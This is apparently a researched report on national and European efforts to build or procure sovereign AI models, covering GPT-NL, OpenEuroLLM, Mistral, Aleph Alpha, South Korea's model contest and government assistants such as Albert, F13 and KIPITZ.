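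TNO expected to prepare GPT‑NL for first use in the last quarter of 2025. CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* reported the model's release in February 2026, under a headline calling it "the only language model that complies with the GDPR", the EU's data protection law. At that point the model was ready only for trials. According to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*, five organisations had been testing a beta version since late February, with ten expected by spring and a commercial roll-out in the second half of the year.

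The evidence since then points to more testing. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) reports that in April the interior ministry took the lead in the next phase and began matching TNO with projects that could try the model. In June the national library, which had supplied old Dutch texts, started studying what it might use GPT-NL for. CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) still described the model as under development then. If the commercial roll-out is on schedule, it will have happened by the end of this month.

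IO+ describes GPT-NL as a tool for settings with clear limits, such as government, finance, healthcare and defence. Its builders are not trying to make a Dutch ChatGPT. Selmar Smit, one of GPT-NL's founders, told IO+ in an earlier interview that it is for documents officials should not send to a foreign company, including police reports.

TNO announced GPT-NL three weeks before a general election, and the project has so far continued after the government that first funded it left office. Responsibility for it has also moved from one ministry to another, and new owners of software projects often re-examine the original aims.

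### OpenEuroLLM and its twenty partners

OpenEuroLLM has a larger budget but has produced less. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* gives its budget as €37.4 million for 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres, an average of about €1.9 million each. The partners want businesses and public services to use the models, which will be fully open.

The project had enough computing time in its first year. Hajic, who leads it, reported 4.5 million GPU hours on an Italian and a Finnish supercomputer for 2025, and in December OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced over 10 million more on four machines. Together these are more than twice what the main training run of the larger Apertus model took, though the chips differ. But the Swiss team worked at neighbouring institutes and used a single computer, while OpenEuroLLM has to run its software on several supercomputers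 and get 20 partners to agree on a plan.

In March 2026 OpenEuroLLM had models with 2 billion parameters, trained to find the best mix of languages. OpenEuroLLM (2026) said that an 8-billion model would follow "by next summer" and a larger one after that, and that the larger plans needed more computing time. The timetable in OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* set 31 July 2026, the project's halfway point, as the date for the first models. When Xu and colleagues compared Apertus 1.5 with fully open rivals in October 2026, they included no OpenEuroLLM model.

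EuroLLM is a separate European project that is easily confused with OpenEuroLLM. Its developers released a 22-billion-parameter model in February 2026, which *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes. Apertus 1.5 beats it on nearly every test, but EuroLLM translated Swiss government texts slightly better than the small Apertus in most language combinations. EuroLLM's smaller group had a working model available while the larger OpenEuroLLM consortium was still deciding how much of each language to include.

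### What builders say they are buying

Xu and colleagues argue that language models are becoming infrastructure, and that public institutions should build some of it in the open so that a few providers don't control it all. Their argument depends largely on being able to trace what a model was trained on. A court that uses Apertus can find out which texts it was trained on, and a newspaper can check whether its articles are among them.

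An office can keep sensitive documents in the building by downloading Gemma or Qwen and running it on its own computers, just as Ticino runs Apertus. This weakens another argument builders make for their models, that they keep such documents at home. Jaggi himself said that Apertus is the same as open-weight models in accessibility, adaptability and practical use. Ticino needed a local model that translates well, and Apertus was one of several that would have met that need.

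The same objection applies to a public model as a fallback, since a downloaded foreign model would also keep working after another American cut-off. A public model would matter more if foreign companies stopped publishing their weights, because the Swiss could then train another one, as long as their Nvidia chips lasted. That protection is only worth paying for if the team that can make the next model stays together.

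*Compliant by design*, from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), counts these people as one of the main returns. Few students anywhere get to work on a modern AI model during their studies, but those at EPFL and ETH Zurich can. The author lists of the two technical reports give some idea of how long people stay. Of the 17 people in the core team for the first Apertus, six were in the core team a year later, two were contributors and nine were no longer listed. The three project leaders were the same. Some of those who left may have moved to Swiss companies, which the builders would count as a success. Still, the French gendarmerie kept its technical staff for much longer.

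### Critics, and the builders' replies

Soon after the launch, some users called Apertus "unusable" and complained that it got basic questions wrong. Lavrovsky replies that it was never meant to rival ChatGPT and is a foundation for others to adapt. This is reasonable for translation, where an adapted Apertus works well enough. It is less convincing for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and are now a large part of what offices want from AI. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, who prefers Apertus for translating sensitive documents, says it does not yet match other open-weight models for agent work.

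A model trained on text up to spring 2024 is also out of date. Jaggi thinks this matters less than it used to, because modern systems look up current information on the web. Web search corrects old facts but not weak reasoning, where the test results show a larger gap.

Critics can point out that demand has been limited, with one canton running a working service and a handful of pilots after a year. The builders have responded by looking for users. In Hack Apertus, a series of programming competitions running in six Swiss cities and online until May 2027, teams build applications that others can reuse. The competitions may produce good ideas, but an office must still be willing to pay someone to maintain a volunteer's prototype. Starting with a specific problem, as Ticino's migration office did with documents it could not send elsewhere, is probably better than building a model and then looking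 for uses.

The complaint about money is the hardest to answer, since capable models are getting cheaper to train but the most advanced ones keep improving. €13.5 million over more than two years pays for few attempts at training a large model. Jaggi wants countries to share expensive computing power, and AI Sweden, a partner in OpenEuroLLM, says no single actor can match the resources such models need. Yet Apertus, GPT-NL, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM are training separate models for overlapping sets of European languages. Pooling their money would make it go further, but OpenEuroLLM, which has the most partners, has so far been the slowest to produce a model.

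## State-backed national AI companies: France, Germany and South Korea

The French company Mistral AI raised €3 billion in September 2026, over 200 times what the Dutch economics ministry gave GPT-NL. France now depends on Mistral for much of the AI it wants its officials to use. Germany once had similar hopes for the Heidelberg firm Aleph Alpha. South Korea is running a contest to choose its national developers. Backing a company brings a government private capital and engineers who have to satisfy paying customers, but the company's owners decide what it builds and who can buy it.

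### Mistral and the French state

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. By mid-2026 it was mainly installing AI tools for large companies and public administrations, according to 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026), and it planned to list its shares on the stock market.

The French state is an important Mistral customer. At the start of 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets all the armed services use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. In June the state began offering several AI tools to all its employees. Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, interviewed David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, that day. Civil servants may not use ChatGPT or similar services and must work with a French model, apparently Mistral's.

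Public bodies can also get Mistral's models through Numspot, a cloud company co-founded by an arm of Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution. Numspot and Mistral first worked together for the Caisse, and in September 2026 they extended the offer to other public bodies and regulated companies, according to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026). A ministry could therefore stop using Mistral's own hosting and keep using its models.

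Mistral is gaining customers more slowly elsewhere. Airbus signed an aerospace agreement with the company in May and extended it to cybersecurity in November (La Lettre, *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité*, 2026). The European Space Agency has signed a letter of intent, which commits it to little (Belfiore, *ESA et Mistral unissent leurs forces pour accélérer l’IA en Europe*, 2026). France also sought EU money for Arcadia, a military command-and-control project that involves Mistral and the defence companies Thales and Safran. Brussels has rejected the project for now as too typically French, while the bidders it shortlisted include about ten manufacturers from several countries (La Lettre, *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels*, 2026). A company backed as a national champion may struggle to persuade other European countries to see it as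 a European one.

### Who owns Mistral, and who supplies it

The French state does not control Mistral. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, became the company's largest shareholder in September 2025, when it invested €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11%. Nvidia and several American venture funds also hold shares, as does Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. Microsoft invested €15 million in 2024.

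Mistral calls its latest funding round the largest sale of shares by a European technology company, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d’euros pour étendre sa « couche d’IA souveraine »* (2026). Investors paid €3 billion for roughly a seventh of the company, at a valuation of just over €21 billion. A stock market listing would spread ownership further.

Mistral is spending heavily on its own European data centres, but the critical chips in them are American. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) adds that Microsoft agreed in July to use part of this capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars. Microsoft also owns shares in Mistral and sells Mistral's models on its cloud. The income helps Mistral buy chips that French ministries could never pay for alone. But if chips ran short, ministries would be competing for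 them with Microsoft, whose office software France is trying to stop using.

Mistral's models trail the best American and Chinese ones. In August 2026 South Korea's science ministry looked at the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of AI models into one score. The best model from outside the United States and China was South Korea's Motif 3, which ranked tenth in the world with a score of 47, so no Mistral model scored higher.

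### Aleph Alpha joins a Canadian company

Aleph Alpha, founded in 2019, built its own language models, called Luminous. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million from German companies including Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. Politicians presented the company as Germany's answer to OpenAI. Much of the money, however, was for research and future orders, not shares.

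Less than a year later its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not enough to build a business on. The company turned to software that helps firms and public authorities run AI, including models made by others. Andrulis has since left the company's management.

On 16 September 2026 Aleph Alpha agreed to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer, in a deal that reportedly values the two at $20 billion (Deutscher 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

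Some German influence will remain through Schwarz. In April it planned to invest €500 million, according to ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026), which also mentions a possible $3 billion from a consortium backed by Canada's government. By late October Schwarz was investing billions, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026). Aleph Alpha, once Germany's national hope, will therefore belong to a Canadian company with a German retailer among its main backers. The German state will be a customer with no evident say in the strategy.

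The companies promise "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" (Cohere, 2026). Such safeguards are most useful if a government can enforce them. For example, a right to keep running the models after a dispute would protect a ministry much better than a promise to keep offices in Berlin.

Public customers could limit the damage by keeping their tools separate from the underlying model. Baden-Württemberg's writing assistant, F13, began on Aleph Alpha's models, and the state later rebuilt it so that it could use other developers' models.

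### South Korea's contest

South Korea chose several companies and made them compete. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the competition in June 2025 and wanted models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. In August it picked five teams and promised them 200 billion won (about $150 million) in total, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected* (2025). Evaluators would remove a team roughly every six months until two were left.

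Most of the support was computing power. Renting 1,000 Nvidia AI chips for one team cost 31 billion won in the second half of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive*. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which rented their own chips to the project, did not qualify for this help at first. The ministry also spent 10 billion won on shared data, including material from the National Archives and the patent office, and provided broadcast video worth 20 billion won. Each team received another 2.8 billion won to prepare its own data.

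| Team | Partners include | Index score, August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | LG Uplus, the chipmaker FuriosaAI | 31 | In the third round |
| SK Telecom | The games company Krafton, the chipmaker Rebellions | 35 | In the third round |
| Upstage | The start-ups Nota, Lablup and Flitto | 37 | In the third round |
| Motif Technologies | Joined in 2026 to fill a vacant place | 47 | Out, August 2026 |
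| Naver Cloud | The American start-up Twelve Labs, universities | – | Out, January 2026 |
| NC AI | Lotte Innovate, universities | – | Out, January 2026 |

### What "from scratch" means

A neural network starts as random numbers, called its initial weights, which training adjusts step by step. For its entry to count as made from scratch, a Korean team had to start from new weights and do the training itself. Teams could use open-source code. The ministry also required that no outside licence restrict the model and that teams credit borrowed work, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

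Naver Cloud broke the rule on weights. Its model handled images and sound as well as text, which requires encoders, components that turn a picture or recording into numbers a language model can process. Naver took the encoders from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and left their weights unchanged. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that outside encoders were common in development but that teams should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience", according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model, but the ministry said this explanation came too late.

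Upstage faced a broader accusation on 1 January 2026, when Ko Seok-hyun, who runs a rival start-up, wrote that it had derived its model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu. He had compared scaling factors in the two models, called LayerNorm parameters, and found them 96.8% similar. The next day Upstage opened its training records to experts in a live broadcast, and Ko apologised a day later (Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*).

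Ko's measure was weak evidence because the factors in any such model tend to be positive and close to each other. Suppose two unrelated models each have factors with average m and standard deviation s. Their cosine similarity, the measure at issue, is then about

m² ÷ (m² + s²)

If the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the result is 1 ÷ 1.04, or 96%, even without any copying. Training records are better evidence because they show the weights changing from random numbers into a finished model.

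Evaluators also criticised Upstage and SK Telecom for not crediting open-source work properly. The ministry treated this as an ethical failing and let both companies advance.

The rule tests whether a team has the skill to train a model, not whether a foreign company could cut it off. Naver could have kept the encoders it had downloaded, but like Yandex it might have relied on Alibaba for the next ones, so the rule makes sense as a way to build skills. In June 2026 Naver released its own image encoder and a small model for military uses such as drone footage (NAVER's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves*, 2026). YandexGPT 5, which began from Qwen's weights, would have failed under the rule. The teams could, however, train on Nvidia's chips without penalty.

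### The best model goes out

The latest completed round ended on 18 August 2026. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and Motif was eliminated although it had the highest index score of the four (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

The scoring explains how this could happen. Benchmarks counted for 40 of 100 points, expert assessment for 35 and user tests for 25. The index supplied 25 of the benchmark points, and by Motif's account its lead of 16 over LG shrank to about four. This fits a simple conversion:

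points = 25 × index score ÷ 100

Motif would then have received 11.75 points and LG 7.75. The gap between the highest and lowest team was 2.4 points in the expert assessment and five in the user assessment, so weak results in both could erase Motif's lead. Ryu said Motif had done somewhat worse on usability.

*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif objected to its elimination, requested the detailed scores and asked whether users could see which company had made each model. The ministry replied that the companies had agreed to the criteria in advance. Officials had published only averages and gaps, so outsiders could not check the result. Critics had also suspected teams of tuning their models to the public tests, but Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, found no evidence of this, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델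 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026).

Giving weight to usability was reasonable, since a ministry gains little from a good model that nobody uses. But the criteria favoured firms that already had customers. The ministry praised SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments and Upstage for its link with the internet portal Daum, and a small research company is unlikely to have either.

Each remaining team has about 1,000 Nvidia chips for the third round, worth around 40 billion won over six months, or about 9,100 won (nearly $7) per chip per hour. Upstage reports in *Solar Open2 250B* that its second-round model took 2 million chip hours, which would cost about $14 million at that price. Many governments could afford to train a model of this quality, but training one that competes with the leaders costs much more, as the ministry concluded that autumn.

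### A new goal before the contest ended

The ministry announced a separate "frontier AI" programme in October. The government plans to buy 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of shares in the company or companies that carry it out, and private investors have to match that amount. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) divides the government's money into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia chips and 800 billion won for training data. The first figure works out to almost $290,000 a chip, so it probably includes servers, networking and other equipment.

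The ministry has dropped its target of reaching 95% of the performance of the world's best models. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete as equals with American companies and wants a model comparable to the top Chinese ones, according to 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*. The original contest continues, but the finalists will concentrate on models for particular industries or join the new frontier programme. The ministry now expects to name the finalists in February 2027 instead of at the end of 2026, and the frontier programme is due to start in March.

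The announcement came a few days after reports that the ministry might drop the final round. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) quotes Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, who wrote, "What was lacking was our strategy." Han pointed out that American and Chinese models were already improving quickly when the contest began. Ryu's defence is that chips were scarce in 2025 and the government had to ration them. The contest also showed officials fairly cheaply who could train a large model, since the original 200 billion won is about 4% of what they now plan to invest.

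### When the supplier is at home

Munich found that replacing Microsoft with its own developers only changed whom it depended on. A country that replaces a foreign AI company with a national one likewise still depends on a company, though the risks are different.

Neither the French state nor Mistral has published enough about prices to show whether ministries pay more than they would elsewhere. Munich got its discount from Microsoft by credibly threatening to leave, and French officials can't make that threat as easily now that the government has ruled out ChatGPT. Ministries can still download open-weight models from Mistral or anyone else, which limits what Mistral can charge. South Korea has kept more suppliers. Besides the contest, it chose groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao to run a free AI service for the public (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service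 for public*). Ryu now wants to concentrate resources, which would help a Korean model catch up but weaken the government's bargaining position.

A national company can also fail its customers without going bankrupt. Politicians had supported Aleph Alpha because it competed in large models, but it gave that up while staying in business. If a foreign supplier did this, a government would look for another, but it may feel obliged to step in when the company is a national one. If the government owns shares, as South Korea plans to, it also loses money.

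Foreign ownership is the risk that has most clearly come true. A merger moved control of Aleph Alpha abroad within three years of its large funding round. South Korea's companies are taking foreign partners too. Naver has announced an investment from Nvidia, and Upstage has named Amazon's cloud its preferred place to build and train models (Amazon's *Upstage and AWS join forces to drive AI innovation*). The ministry has not decided whether to allow foreign investors in the frontier programme. France screens foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, including AI, but blocking a sale doesn't replace the money the buyer would have brought to a struggling company.

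Emmanuel Macron made Mistral a symbol of French innovation, as FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) notes. His political favour has helped the company so far, but he cannot run again in 2027, and a successor may be less attached to it. In South Korea, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, ran LG AI Research until 2025. LG then won the first round, with full marks from users, and survived the second with the lowest index score. But Ha Jung-woo, the president's AI adviser during the first round, came from Naver, which the ministry eliminated. Nothing published shows that either man influenced the results, though publishing the full scores would have made suspicions of favouritism easier to dismiss.

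The Korean government has also supported companies that lost out in its contest. Naver Cloud won a state contract for a cybersecurity model in September, eight months after its elimination (The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, 2026), and Kakao and KT, which had failed to get into the contest, are running the public AI service. This keeps several teams at work, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a company receives money for the quality of its work or for being Korean.

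### Is a national company worth backing?

The best argument for this route is scale. Mistral's investors have given it far more money than any public research project in Europe has received, and Microsoft's order will help pay for more chips. Apertus depends on time at a public computing centre that other scientists also want to use. A company with customers in several countries also depends less on one government's budget.

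South Korea's contest supports the argument about talent. Bae cites a Stanford count of eight notable South Korean models in 2025, behind only the United States and China (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전*). Motif, a start-up with a small research staff, overtook every company outside those two countries within months of joining the contest. Motif had built models before, so it's unclear how much the contest contributed, but state-funded chips probably helped.

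The companies' export results are less convincing so far. The Korean teams let other companies use their models commercially, which may spread the models without earning the teams much. Mistral has large foreign customers, but in its most valuable known deal it rents computing capacity to Microsoft, which could rent that from others.

Critics ask why anyone would choose the national model when better ones exist. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to prefer a frontier model as soon as a Korean one appears. Bae admits that many Korean workplaces already use Chinese open-weight models, but replies that industries don't always need the largest model and also care about cost, speed and security. That is true of many office tasks, but a downloaded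 foreign model can meet the same needs, as it could for Apertus's users. A national company, like the Swiss team, adds the ability to build the next model, which Aleph Alpha's customers lost when the firm changed its business.

Another objection is that the money leaves the country anyway. About 83% of South Korea's planned frontier investment is for Nvidia equipment. The chips would at least stay in Korea, where engineers could use them for any model. American officials would find it harder to take them back than to cut off an online service, but they could still block sales of the next generation. The Korean chipmakers FuriosaAI and Rebellions belong to contest teams, but the new plan names only Nvidia's chips.

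## Running other people's models: government AI services, sovereign clouds and chips

Most governments that give their staff an AI assistant download or rent a model and build their own application around it, without having trained a model or invested in a company that does. France, the German state of Baden-Württemberg and the German federal government have all done this since 2023. Each has changed the model, the supplier or the servers, or made plans to, and those changes are the best evidence so far of how hard it is to switch models.

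### Albert gives way to a closed model

DINUM, the French state's digital directorate, began with a tool called Albert. Gabriel Attal, then prime minister, presented it in April 2024 as an aid for advisers at France Services, the counters where people get help with paperwork from several agencies. When an adviser typed a question, Albert searched official documents for relevant passages, and a language model used them to draft an answer. Albert used Meta's Llama 3.1 and open models from Mistral, according to DualMedia's *Albert*. DINUM could download these models, so neither Meta nor Mistral could switch Albert off.

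In November 2025 DINUM instead agreed with the finance ministry to test Mistral's proprietary models until June 2026 (Ministère de l'économie, *Convention de délégation de gestion*, 2025). DINUM promised an assistant running on Mistral Medium, version 3 or later, by the end of the year. The models ran on dedicated servers at Outscale, a French cloud company, under SecNumCloud, a French security certification that also limits non-European ownership. The agreement capped the finance ministry's share of the cost at €129,849.

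The trial gave out 10,000 licences across the civil service between December 2025 and June 2026, according to *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an evaluation by DITP, the state's reform directorate. Other administrations also took part, so the cost per licence can't be calculated from the finance ministry's share.

With Albert, the state could have kept using Llama after a dispute with Meta. It could keep using Mistral Medium after a dispute with Mistral only if its contract with the company allows it to keep the weights, and the agreement between DINUM and the finance ministry does not mention them. France is now better protected against an American order but depends more on one company's decisions. It gained a commercial model and a supplier that also offers transcription, text recognition in scans and help with programming, all of which the trial was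 meant to test. DINUM wanted the results to guide purchases from mid-2026. Testing before buying is sensible, but many software migrations did the reverse.

Brandsit's *France is focusing on sovereignty and domestic artificial intelligence* reports that the successor, L'Assistant, opened to civil servants in June 2026. A €655 million AI plan also includes a single chatbot for the whole civil service, but most of the money will go to computing capacity, research and support for businesses, according to The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*. The government promised this "single and sovereign" assistant for the end of 2026. In a written question, a member of the Assemblée nationale complained that the government had not said where the assistant would run.

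Albert survives in a more limited form. The Académie de Versailles, a regional school authority, lists it in a staff guide as an API, an interface through which programmers send text to a model and get an answer back. DINUM's small staff probably found it easier to maintain the connection to the models than to develop a chatbot that could compete with commercial ones.

Some evidence suggests that tools like Albert help. The French social affairs inspectorate and two other inspectorates reported that AI document search had cut the time staff took to answer users of the Services Publics + programme from 19 days to three (IGAS, 2026). This compares response times before and after the change, so other changes may have contributed.

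### F13 loses its first developer

Baden-Württemberg's assistant, F13, came from InnoLab, the state government's innovation unit. Aleph Alpha, the Heidelberg firm that later agreed to merge with Cohere, built the prototype with InnoLab, and the cloud partner was STACKIT, the Schwarz Group's cloud business, according to Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2025). The state administration began using F13 in July 2024. heise online's *Federal Employment Agency plans to spend 19 million euros on AI* lists its first functions as research, fact checking, translation, drafting, summaries and transcription.

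Aleph Alpha writes that the two partners pursued different strategies once the prototype was finished and that it is no longer involved. InnoLab continued F13 as an open-source project and rebuilt it to work with other developers' models. Baden-Württemberg therefore kept its application after losing its model supplier, which Munich could not do when makers of specialist software stopped supporting Linux.

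No detailed account of what it cost to change F13's model appears to be public. The state budget contains €800,000 more from 2025 for expanding and running F13, according to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2026). That money had to cover much more than the model change, so the change probably did not cost millions. F13 was also young and handled self-contained tasks such as summaries, which made it easier to switch than a system connected to every office's files.

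Because the code is open, other governments can adopt it. Saarland is running a pilot, according to Peter's *F13 in Saarland*, a post on the blog of an IT firm that promotes such systems. Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry has published a second open-source design, KIVA, for running AI models without depending on one supplier. North Rhine-Westphalia's digital ministry describes KIVA in a paper on cooperation between the states, which is meant to prevent parallel development (MHKBD NRW, 2026).

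### KIPITZ moves house

KIPITZ is the German federal government's AI portal, run by its IT service centre, ITZBund. An April 2024 ministry paper, published by FragDenStaat (2024), set out four stages for the portal. The first three would use Microsoft's Azure cloud so that officials could start quickly, and the last would move the portal to ITZBund's own hardware. Relying on Microsoft in this way is safe only if the final move happens.

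Later evidence suggests that ITZBund did build its own capacity. *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung* (Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a modular platform that can run models on ITZBund's servers or connect to models elsewhere. heise online's *Invisible Revolution* reports a 2026 budget of €1.7 million for KIPITZ and estimated hardware costs of €40 million. The models are open, but ITZBund has kept its own code closed, so a state can't copy KIPITZ as Saarland can copy F13.

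The KIPITZ portal is due to move again. In May 2026 the federal digital ministry awarded Deutsche Telekom and SAP a contract for an AI platform shared by the federal government, states and municipalities, after Google and the IT firm adesso withdrew their complaints about the tender, according to T-Systems' *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026). KIberblick's *KI-Cloud und GovTech* (2026) values the contract at up to €250 million. iGuRu's *Germany's own cloud for its own AI* reports that KIPITZ will be among the first applications and that a group including the IT firm SVA and Schwarz's cloud business will also supply the platform. SVA already looks after KIPITZ at ITZBund, so some of the people who know the system will work on the new platform too.

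The number of officials who use KIPITZ is hard to determine. When the Left Party asked where the federal government used AI, the digital ministry replied that it could no longer clearly separate AI from other software, because AI was now part of firewalls, word processors and other standard programs. In July 2026 the government told the Bundestag that officials could use AI for speeches, articles and general office work as long as a person checked the result.

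### How ready federal projects are to switch

Wachsmann and colleagues surveyed the federal administration's AI projects in February 2025. Of the 85 projects they contacted, 33 used language models and completed the questionnaire. Fifteen of these were in operation and the rest were in development or planning. Only four reported a budget of €1 million or more.

Eleven projects used a version of Llama, seven Mistral, five OpenAI and three DeepSeek. Seventeen ran the model on their own machines. The researchers concluded that authorities could replace their models with low to medium effort, and that losing a model would not stop the administration from working, because staff used the tools only as an aid.

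The answers to the more specific questions are less reassuring. Only 11 projects could switch freely between models from different developers inside their application. When the researchers asked project leaders to divide 100 points among their reasons for choosing a model, performance got about 20 on average and cost about 12. Only three projects gave ten or more points to the ability to switch, which offices also tended to overlook when they chose word processors.

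The researchers also scored each project on several indicators, each worth up to three points:

score = 100 × points received ÷ (3 × number of indicators)

The average score for the ability to change models was 39.7. It was low partly for a reason that has little to do with models: the researchers deducted points from projects that did not publish their own application as open source, and only 11 did or planned to. Project leaders also rated their own projects, and the survey is nearly two years old. Still, if a third of the projects could change models freely, the others would have needed more work to switch after a sudden cut-off.

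### What has to be redone

An application sends requests to a model through an API. Many programs for serving models copy OpenAI's API format, so switching models may require changing only the address and the model's name in the code, though most of the work of switching is not programming.

Developers write long instructions, called prompts, that tell a model how to answer, and they adjust the wording until that particular model answers as intended. The same instructions may not work on a new model, so somebody has to test and rewrite them. If the authority has trained the old model further on its own documents, it loses that training when it switches, because the training is stored in the old model's weights. It can usually keep a searchable collection of documents, but has to index everything again if it also replaces the smaller model that does the indexing.

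The authority also needs test questions with answers its own experts have checked. Without them, nobody can tell whether the new model is worse at, say, housing benefit questions until clerks complain. An office with such a set can compare two models in days.

Hardware may rule out a switch altogether. A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it, and the space it needs is roughly

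memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bytes per parameter

Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. DeepSeek's V3 model, with 671 billion, needs about 670 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. A ministry that bought four chips with 80 gigabytes each can run the first model but not the second, so its choice of models depends partly on how many chips it bought.

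### A closed model in a German cloud

The most capable models are closed, so a state that wants one has to rent it. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service that would bring OpenAI's models to German public employees through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary (SAP, 2025). Delos runs on Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP planned to start with 4,000 AI chips in Germany, according to The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform*.

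Delos Cloud (2024) owns the infrastructure, runs the platform and sells the licences, while Microsoft supplies the technology. A German company can therefore hold the encryption keys, the codes that make stored data readable. Holding the keys does not fully protect data that a language model processes, because the model has to work on readable text. Whoever runs the servers can in principle see that text while the model is working.

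Microsoft supplies the updates for the Delos cloud. If it stopped, the cloud would keep running at first, but without security fixes it would soon become unsafe for government work. OpenAI controls the model's weights. The model needs a copy of them on the German servers to run there, but when the companies announced the service, they did not say whether Delos could keep using that copy if OpenAI withdrew.

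German law governs Delos, but two of its essential suppliers are American and subject to the CLOUD Act. Delos's ownership should keep the data out of American authorities' reach as long as Microsoft has no access to it. Microsoft cannot offer the same protection on its own cloud. Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He said this had never happened.

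Local hosting offers much less protection against an export order. The order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 was based on users' nationality. A similar order against OpenAI would cover a German clerk in Bonn even if the server were in the same building.

SAP and OpenAI planned to launch their service on Delos Cloud in 2026. In June the consultancy Sopra Steria agreed to help public bodies move to Delos Cloud (Mittelstand Cafe, *Sopra Steria schließt strategische Partnerschaft mit Delos Cloud*, 2026), so Delos was preparing for customers by then. It is unclear whether any authority is using OpenAI's models there yet.

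The federal government has kept a European alternative open without committing to it. It signed a letter of intent with Mistral and SAP in November 2025, but told parliament this month that it has made no binding agreement since, according to the Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026). SAP is also a partner in OpenAI for Germany and in the shared federal AI platform, so the government will probably deal with SAP whichever model it chooses.

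| Service | Models | Who runs them | What the state keeps if the model's developer withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert | Llama 3.1 and open Mistral models | DINUM | The weights and the application |
| French trial of 2025–26 | Mistral Medium, closed | Outscale, on dedicated servers | The application, and the model only if the contract allows it |
| F13 | Aleph Alpha's at first, now interchangeable | Baden-Württemberg, with STACKIT as cloud partner | The application and any open weights |
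| KIPITZ | Mainly open-weight models | ITZBund, moving to the shared federal platform | The application and the weights |
| OpenAI for Germany | OpenAI's closed models | Delos Cloud | Its data, with no known right to the model |

### The prosecutor's mailbox

Europeans who worry about relying on American suppliers usually cite the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 Donald Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions bar American companies from providing services to him. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to the Swiss provider Proton.

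Microsoft said that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both accounts can be true, because Khan lost his mailbox while the court as a whole kept its service. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own technicians disconnected him.

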